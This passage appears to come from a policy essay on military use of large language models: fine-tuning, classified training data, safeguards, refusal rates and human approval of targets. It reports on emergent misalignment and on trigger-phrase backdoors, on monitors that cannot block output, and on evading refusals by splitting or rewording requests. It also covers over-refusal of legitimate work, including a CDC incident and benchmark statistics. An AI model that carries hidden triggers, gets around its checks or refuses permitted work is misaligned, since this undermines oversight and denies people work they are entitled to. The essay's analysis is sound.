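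General models have kept improving since, and the best one Johns and colleagues tested correctly answered 95.4 percent of their questions on military law and ethics. Fine-tuning on public manuals therefore looks temporarily useful for a small model that has to run on the army's own computers, and much less useful for a leading commercial model.

One of Ruiz and Sell's examples shows both the benefit and a risk. They asked TRACLM and a rival model for the eight principles of sustainment, the Army's term for keeping troops supplied, and then asked a follow-up about "Class III and Class V" supplies. TRACLM correctly identified these as fuel and ammunition, while the rival model misidentified Class V as repair parts. Ruiz and Sell also credit TRACLM with perfect recall of the eight principles, but it gave "awareness" where the Army's manual has "integration". An error like this is easy to miss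 when the answer uses the right jargon, apparently even for the people who built the model.

Retrieval works better than fine-tuning when an officer needs the exact wording of a manual, because it can show the page. It is also easier to keep up to date, since a clerk can replace an old manual in a database, while a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old rule.

Records of what an army actually did are harder to use than manuals, which describe how it means to operate. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) quotes an employee of Scale AI, a data company, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon. He gives the example of an aircraft that departed from its planned route. Nobody had collected the reason, because it was in a chat system. People have to find and label such records before a model can learn much from them.

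### Classified reports

So far the Pentagon has mainly used large models to read classified documents, without training the models on them. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to have companies such as OpenAI and xAI train copies of their models on classified data in approved data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

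The main reason to train military models on secret records is that they cover things the public web does not. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, recommends training in two stages. A model would first learn military language from unclassified text. It would then be trained on classified libraries covering matters such as a rival navy's real capabilities, using a system with no internet connection.

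The main danger is a leak inside the military. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the Pentagon could give people information above their clearance, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. For example, an analyst with access only to satellite images might ask why a militia's plans keep failing, and a model trained on agents' reports might answer with the name of an informant.

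A database can keep users from seeing documents they aren't cleared for because each document carries a marking, and software checks the user's clearance before opening it. Training spreads the content of the documents across billions of parameters, none of which carries a marking. A filter on the model's answers would have to recognise a secret even when it was paraphrased, translated or only hinted at. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of users, but ten restricted programmes allow 1,024 combinations of access (2¹⁰). Even if only a few dozen occurred in practice, it would have to train and test a model for each.

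When a model retrieves classified documents from a database instead of being trained on them, the documents keep their classification markings. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes systems that let analysts retrieve only the data their job requires. Retrieval also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a report turns out to be false, as the record on the Minab school did, someone can delete it from the database, whereas removing it from a model may mean training the model again.

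But retrieval provides facts and does little to teach a skill. A model that wasn't trained on overhead images of a particular radar won't reliably recognise it just by retrieving a page about it. Training on secret data makes most sense for skills like this, in a model whose users all have the same clearance. For names, places and plans, which are the most dangerous things to leak, retrieval is usually the better choice.

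Text that staff type into a model could also become training data. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps this text in its own environment and does not train on it, according to Fortune (2026). This is a sensible default, because a secret typed by mistake could otherwise appear in the model's answer to someone else.

### Combat footage

Ukraine probably has the largest collection of recent combat footage available to any democracy. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had stored two million hours by December 2024, its founder told Reuters. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine would set up a system to let allies train AI on its combat data. He has also called the data one of the country's "cards" in dealing with other governments.

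The footage shows tanks under netting, in smoke and half buried in mud, conditions that test ranges rarely reproduce. It also often shows whether an attack worked. Image-recognition models benefit most from the footage, but large models that accept images can learn from it too.

Anyone who trains a model on Ukrainian drone footage needs to consider what the footage leaves out. Drone crews film mostly what they are hunting, so the archive may contain thousands of armoured vehicles and relatively few tractors. A model trained on it could do well on a Ukrainian battlefield but mistake farm machinery for armour elsewhere. Russia can also poison the data without access to a computer, by putting out decoys. If a Ukrainian analyst labels an inflatable tank as a real one, the model learns the mistake.

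Allies also learn a lot about Ukrainian tactics from the footage. Ukraine could reduce that risk by letting allies train their models on Ukrainian computers, so that the videos never leave the country.

### Intercepted conversations

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli unit that had stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, was building a large model from intercepted Palestinian communications. A former intelligence technologist had told a conference that the project tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever held. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had started using it.

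Commercial models are trained mostly on written Arabic, but people speak in dialect on the phone, so intercepted calls provide language data that these models mostly lack. The calls also contain details of the private lives of people nobody suspected of anything. A model trained on these calls could help an officer ask questions about a whole population in ordinary language. One source told the reporters that AI helped the unit track human rights activists and Palestinian construction as well as prevent attacks.

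Phone calls are also easy to misread. People joke, boast and exaggerate when they talk to friends, and someone who says he wants to kill his brother-in-law usually doesn't mean it. The model's summary of the call may leave out the laugh that showed he was joking.

### Why most of the people a model flags may be innocent

Even a fairly accurate model will mostly flag the wrong people if it searches for something rare. The numbers in this example are invented. Among 2,000,000 people, 2,000 are fighters. A model finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

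| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Others | 19,980 | 1,978,020 | 1,998,000 |
| Total | 21,780 | 1,978,220 | 2,000,000 |

Of the 21,780 people flagged, 1,800 are fighters, or about 8 percent. The other 92 percent are not. Yet the model has classified 99 percent of the population correctly, so a salesman could honestly call it 99 percent accurate. (A model that flagged nobody would score 99.9 percent.)

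Even if the model found every fighter, the share of flagged people who are fighters would rise only to about 9 percent. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of those flagged to be fighters, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 non-fighters. An army could also search a smaller group. If intelligence had already placed all 2,000 fighters in a district of 200,000 people, about 48 percent of the people the same model flagged there would be fighters.

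A second check with the same error rates would raise the share to 89 percent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first model's, which they usually would not be. For example, if both checks rely on records of who phoned whom, both will wrongly flag a taxi driver whom half the militia calls.

Reports about Lavender show how easily people can confuse these figures. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of the people it had flagged and finding that about 90 percent were connected to Hamas. This 90 percent is a share of the people flagged, like the 8 percent in the example, so it is a much better result than a 90 percent detection rate. But the magazine also reported that Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people. If the sample was representative, up to about 3,700 of them had no connection to Hamas, and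 having one doesn't by itself make someone a fighter. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change more than its designers intend. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security holes into computer code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as praising the idea that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

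In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a class on computer security. The wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. The model seems to have learned more from the apparent intention behind the code than from the code itself. In another version, the misbehaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so testers could miss it, as they could with a poisoned model.

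It is unclear whether anyone has tested for this effect in military fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues used no military data. Ruiz and Sell mostly measured knowledge, but they also ran a public test of truthfulness, on which the third TRACLM scored 50.3 percent and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 48.5 percent. The result is slightly reassuring, although the test was not designed to detect broad misalignment. An army may also have run unpublished tests.

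The control experiment gives some reason to expect that training on lawful military work would do less damage. A manual on when soldiers may shoot has an open purpose and sets limits on it. Secretly harmful code for a cyber unit, or scripts for deceiving an enemy, look more like the examples that caused the problem. Developers could state the legitimate purpose in each example, as in the security class, and check the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after training. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect, so the damage may be easy to repair once someone notices it.

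The Pentagon has shown interest in a kind of training that would make this check worthwhile. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), The Intercept published a document describing "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this wording is not in the signed contract, although a government lawyer initially confirmed that it was. Training a model to accept more military requests does not necessarily make it misaligned, but the result probably depends on whether the training examples show it helping only with lawful orders or with any request.

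### Adapting commercial models

The Pentagon mostly adapts commercial models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that four leading developers agreed in July 2025 contracts to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and that these prototypes became the basis of tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. The companies had already paid to develop the underlying models.

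The best argument for this approach is that the leading model changes so often. Emil Michael told reporters in September that the leader changes every month, perhaps every week, so the Pentagon needs several models. According to Vincent, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael has an obvious interest in saying so after forcing the change, but the general point doesn't depend on his account. An army that spent three years building its own model might well find that a commercial model available to any business was better.

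Heavy fine-tuning weakens this advantage because it changes the parameters of only one model, so the Pentagon has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests whenever it switches to another. With retrieval, it can switch models and keep the same documents.

### Building separate models

A separate military model would give the Pentagon control over where the training data came from. No supplier could withdraw the model or train its own limits into it, a possibility the appeals court treated as a risk in Anthropic's case. It would also have no public version for enemies to search for weaknesses, as an adapted commercial model does. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which the same attack worked on several models. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

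Money is probably a smaller obstacle to the Pentagon training a leading model than recruiting the engineers, securing the chips and repeating the effort every few months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Leading models have become far more expensive since, but the Pentagon's annual budget is roughly $1 trillion.

Data is an even bigger obstacle. The Army publications that Ruiz and Sell collected contain about 80 million word fragments, and they note that even a small model needs trillions. Secret archives would add a lot, but they contain too little about ordinary life for a model to learn to tell a wedding from a rally. A separate model would therefore still need a huge amount of general text. Its builders could choose that text more carefully than companies do, keep better records of it, and leave out pages that anyone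 can edit, though this would exclude some useful information. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that such a model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data. They ask governments to assess whether building one is feasible and don't claim to know that it is.

As a compromise, the Pentagon could take an open-weight American model and continue training it on Pentagon computers. No supplier could then switch the model off or change it remotely, but the model would already have been trained on web data, including any that had been poisoned. *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Reflection, two of the seven companies with classified-network agreements, make open-weight models, and that Michael has called an American alternative to China's open models a priority.

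Separate models would also end most restraint by companies, because no developer would be left to write a usage policy. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that are ultimately obligations of the state. Michael would agree, though the two want very different rules. Anyone who trusts Anthropic's limits more than the Pentagon's would be worse off, unless Congress had passed its own limits.

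The Pentagon can make a different choice for each task. For memos and planning documents, an adapted commercial model with retrieval is cheaper and probably better. The case for a separate model is strongest for narrow tasks where a planted fault could kill people, such as recognising vehicles from a drone. Such a model can be small, so engineers might be able to trace all its data. Analysing a target file is a harder case because it requires both a leading model's general knowledge and traceable data, and no available model offers both. Whatever model the Pentagon uses for that, it would benefit from building its own set of carefully labelled files, which it could also use to train or test every later model.

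## Which safeguards should military models have?

Well-chosen training data makes a model less likely to err, but an officer may still make an improper request, or the model may misread a proper one. A military model can have six layers of safeguards against this: the values and refusals its developer trained into it, filters and monitoring around it, a usage policy, testing before deployment, human approval of what it proposes, and logs that somebody reviews afterwards. Extra layers help only if they fail for different reasons. For instance, a filter made from the same model may well miss what the model misses.

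### How Claude Gov was set up

The best public record of a military model's safeguards is the August 27, 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Much of the order's technical detail comes from sworn statements by Anthropic staff, but the government did not dispute that detail and relied on part of it.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The commercial version also has software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt. It could not block a prompt or change an answer, and Anthropic could not see the scores. A monitor like this can prevent harm only if an official reads the scores and acts on them.

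Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought for months over the two remaining bans, although no technical controls enforced the policy. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

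A deployed Claude model does not change on its own. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to approve it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model with prompts that imitate real use, then compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback.

Anthropic therefore had a great deal of influence over the model before delivery and almost none afterwards. In April, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether the company could affect its models "before or after" delivery (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026, *Two Courts, Two Postures*). At a July hearing, a government lawyer argued that influence before delivery was worrying enough. He said that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do that with a model, and that any update might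 contain a new, undisclosed guardrail (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

Nobody can find a limit trained into a model by reading its parameters. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and it could also require developers to list the limits they have trained in, then test for each one.

### What OpenAI says it kept

By the account in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), that company keeps much more control:

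| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained limits | Yes | Yes, in a version for government users | Yes, no "guardrails off" models |
| Filters | Can sometimes intervene | None that can intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Monitoring | By Anthropic | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | By OpenAI, with cleared staff involved |
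| Control after delivery | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors | Shared, because OpenAI runs the filters |

OpenAI probably overstates what this arrangement can do when it says it can verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. A filter can examine a prompt and an answer, but not what the officer does next. A request to merge two lists of phone numbers looks the same whether the numbers belong to Americans or to foreigners. Cleared staff could ask about the request, which is an advantage over Claude Gov, but secrecy rules would keep them from telling the public what they learned.

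A company that can update its filters during an operation can also interrupt the operation. Emil Michael feared that Anthropic might do this, although it had no means to, yet the Pentagon accepted that OpenAI could. Officials may have trusted OpenAI not to use this power. President Trump's June memorandum is meant to rule out such interruptions, so OpenAI may find it hard to keep these filters.

Outsiders can't check how many trained refusals remain in OpenAI's military models. The company says it rejected the Pentagon's draft request for "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept found that the agreement signed on February 27 has a section under the same heading as the draft clause, but the government blacked out its entire text. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably meant little or no safeguards. Which requests a model refuses matters more than how many, though, since a model that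 refuses only one request in 10,000 might still refuse every request to plan a massacre.

### How often models refuse legitimate requests

The best-known refusal of legitimate government work happened outside the military. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic says it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. Judge Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the model's limits maliciously or negligently, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

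At the July hearing she pointed out that the CDC had not been using a government version. The government's lawyer replied that the incident still showed what the Pentagon fears, a guardrail that blocks permitted work when lives are at risk. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency had the wrong version for its work. But it does show that a developer may not learn of a wrongful refusal until a customer runs into it, and a unit under fire can't wait for a fix as a laboratory usually can.

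Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Some models refused almost everything, and the highest refusal rate was 98.2 percent. The rate of evasive answers ranged from 0 to 21.3 percent. The test used questions that models seemed likely to refuse, and the researchers develop military models themselves, so 98.2 percent is closer to a worst case than to an officer's normal experience. Johns and colleagues, whose questions avoided violent wording, saw hardly any refusals.

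An evasive answer can do more damage than a refusal, because an officer may mistake it for a complete answer.

Refusals also depend on vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* draws on 2,390 real examples from an American student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive terms 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral wording. This is close to the opposite of what a safeguard should do, because it hinders honest soldiers who use the normal jargon of their job more than attackers who choose innocent words.

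Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, measured refusals and respect for the law together. They gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military lawyers wrote checklists, and three large models used them to grade the answers:

| Model | Refused | Followed the law when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
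| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 31.0% |

The paper concludes that how often a model refuses is unrelated to how well it follows the law. That fits the three closed models at the top, since Claude refused least and complied with the law most. Across all nine models, however, those that refuse more also tend to comply more, probably because larger companies put more work into both. The figures need some caution because Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models graded the answers, including their own, and the tests supposedly took place in January and February 2026, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro.

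In the same study, all three closed models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. This suggests that the refusals depend more on political sensitivity than on law.

The small models also became much worse at following the law when the researchers compressed them by storing each parameter less precisely, so that the model fits on a smaller device. Llama 3.2 3B followed the law in 31 percent of cases at normal precision and in only 7.5 percent at the strongest compression. A drone or a soldier's laptop without a network connection would need a small model of this kind. Trained values would then be weakest on devices where no company filter or distant reviewer could intervene.

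### Three answers to a doubtful order

Suppose an officer tells a model to send a drone against a building listed as a barracks, and the model finds a web page suggesting that it is now a school.

One answer is that the model should obey any order, including this one, and people should bear the responsibility. The officer may know something the model doesn't, such as a report from yesterday that the school has moved out. An enemy who knew that the model refused to attack schools could also create fake school websites for its barracks. Obedience is predictable, and it leaves decisions with commanders whom a court can punish.

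The main objection is that soldiers can refuse orders, and obedient machines would remove that check. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar share Amodei's worry that a small group with AI would no longer need such people. The threat of punishment also does little to deter a leader who expects to control the courts afterwards.

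Another answer is to hold the model to a soldier's standard. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, but it does not excuse a soldier who obeys one that a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would know to be unlawful. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives the example of an order to fire on shipwrecked people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law for their users. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before the government gives agents any of its power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when someone tells them not to. Davidson and his co-authors also want military AI to refuse to help with a coup.

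This rule would restore the check that soldiers provide without giving a company any say over policy, because legislators write the law. Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted to go beyond what Congress had passed would not apply. The rule would also affect very little military work, since few orders are obviously criminal.

Its main weakness is that an order's lawfulness usually depends on the facts rather than its wording. "Strike building 14" can be a lawful order or a war crime, depending on who is inside and what the officer knows. A model that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders would probably carry out the strike on the possible school, because one web page does not make the order obviously criminal. In a coup, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and the model would have to work out who the lawful president was.

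It is also unclear whether engineers can build such a model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's technical limits as well as its legal basis. A model might follow the law in tests but not in service. An officer can also use tactics on a model that would not work on a sergeant, such as splitting an unlawful plan into harmless-looking tasks or rewording a refused request. If a model agrees to an unlawful request 10 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Even supporters are fairly cautious. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the technology "plausibly desirable".

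The remaining answer is that the developer should choose a wider set of requests for the model to refuse. The law may lag behind what AI makes possible, as it does with purchased data, and the developer knows best how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that he based his proposed limits on Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on doubts about how the Pentagon runs its operations.

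The main objection is that nobody elected the developer. Its knowledge of failure modes also doesn't strictly require a refusal, since it could warn the Pentagon about them and let commanders decide. People who trust the company more than the commanders will find a warning inadequate.

Disclosure would meet much of the objection, because the Pentagon can buy another model if a developer lists its extra limits before the sale. A soldier's standard would then be the minimum for any model that can act on its own, and simple obedience would be enough for tools whose output a person properly checks. A model that refuses should say so immediately and plainly, because quietly doing worse work would be close to the sabotage the Pentagon says it fears.

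### When a refusal is worth its cost

The three answers partly reflect different estimates of two costs. Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, C the cost of refusing a lawful order, and H the harm from carrying out an unlawful one. Obeying then costs pH on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)C. Refusing is better if

pH > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + H).

For the building that may be a school, suppose we assign invented values of 10 to the harm of not striking a real barracks and 90 to the harm of bombing a school. The model should refuse if the probability that the strike is unlawful exceeds 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent.

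Unlawful orders are rare, so most flagged orders will be lawful, just as most of the people a model flags as fighters may be innocent. If one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the model flags 90 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones, only about 8.3 percent of flagged orders are unlawful. That is just below the bar, so by the formula the model should obey even the orders it has flagged.

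It usually has a better option, which is to ask someone. If a lawyer can settle the matter at a cost of 1 in lost time, the average costs for a flagged order are:

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Carry out the order | 7.4 |
| Refuse it | 9.2 |
| Ask the lawyer first | 1.0 |

With these numbers, and assuming the lawyer is always right, asking is best whenever p is between about 1 and 90 percent. A model that can stop and ask therefore rarely needs to refuse outright. The exception is an emergency, such as having 90 seconds to shoot down a missile, when stopping to ask could mean failing to intercept it. But in missile defence a wrong refusal is also usually far worse than a wrong shot. If C is 90 and H is 10, the model should refuse only when it is more than 90 percent sure that firing is unlawful.

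The formula is only as reliable as its inputs. A model's estimate of p may be badly wrong, and an enemy can manipulate it. Engineers cannot determine C and H by experiment, because these values express how much a country values its soldiers' safety against the lives of foreign civilians. Setting them in a model is therefore a political decision. The soldier's standard also involves such a decision, since presuming that orders are lawful amounts to setting a high threshold.

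### What human approval adds

Asking a person helps only if the person really examines the question. Experiments give good reason to doubt that this happens automatically.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

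A second reviewer may not solve the problem. In a follow-up study in 2000, two-person crews missed problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Warning people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems. Missing a problem is like what happened at Minab, where nobody flagged a target file as out of date.

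Time pressure makes decisions worse, but it seems to do less harm when people make their own judgment before seeing a computer's advice. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) had people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with either nine or 4.5 seconds per image. With less time, people who saw the computer's advice first did worse, as did people with no computer, but those who inspected the image before seeing the advice did not. Armed forces could copy this by having an officer judge a target before seeing the software's recommendation, which is nearly the opposite of what Maven does when it presents a ranked list.

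Experience with AI also affects how much people trust its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly too sceptical of it, while people with a little more relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more trusting of AI.

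Targeting officers have more training than students and members of the public, and may face a court. That could make them more careful, and Skitka and her colleagues did find that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. But trained crews have failed in similar ways. In 2003, the software of American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy jet as threats, and the batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that some Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had flagged, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army said that its analysts examined each target independently.

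Proper review takes fewer people than one might expect from the speed of modern targeting. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, one person working an eight-hour shift would have about 85 seconds for each target. Central Command's civilian-harm team had ten people before Hegseth's cuts, and a team of that size would have about 14 minutes for each target, enough for an internet search that might have found the school.

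Commanders can also measure whether approval works. Airports insert fictional images of weapons into the X-ray queue to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could likewise put false targets, such as schools, into its review queue, with a lock to stop any strike on them, and record how many the reviewers catch. If a team approves most of the false targets, its review does not work as a safeguard, even if the regulations count it as one.

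### Who should set and audit each layer

Whoever sets a layer should not be the only one to check it, because people seldom look hard for faults in their own work. One reasonable division for the United States would be:

| Layer | Who sets it | Who audits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Congress sets the legal minimum, and the developer discloses anything further | Cleared testers from outside the company and the programme |
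| Filters and monitoring | The Pentagon, with the developer's technical help | The Pentagon's inspector general |
| Usage policy | The developer and the Pentagon, by contract | Congressional committees that can read the full text |
| Testing | The Pentagon's independent test office | The Government Accountability Office |
| Human approval | Commanders, above a minimum set by law | The civilian-harm team, using planted targets |
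| Logs | The Pentagon, in a form that nobody can secretly alter | The inspector general, Congress's auditors and, in a dispute, courts |

Under this scheme, the developer has a small role after delivery. This concedes a good deal to Michael, because a company would no longer run filters that could stop an operation. In return, the Pentagon would have to let people outside the chain of command see how it uses the models. For example, an inspector would receive Claude Gov's risk scores, which would otherwise stay in a system where the developer cannot read them.

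The Pentagon might object that more auditors would mean more leaks and delays. Leaks are a fair concern, but cleared inspectors and congressional staff already handle equally sensitive programmes. Auditors can read logs and examine approvals after a strike, without slowing it, so the concern about delay applies mainly to testing.

A harder problem is that the executive branch controls several of the auditors. Hegseth halved the independent test office and cut the civilian-harm teams, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress. To audit these models, it would need staff who can test them and a legal right, which the Pentagon could not waive, to see the logs.
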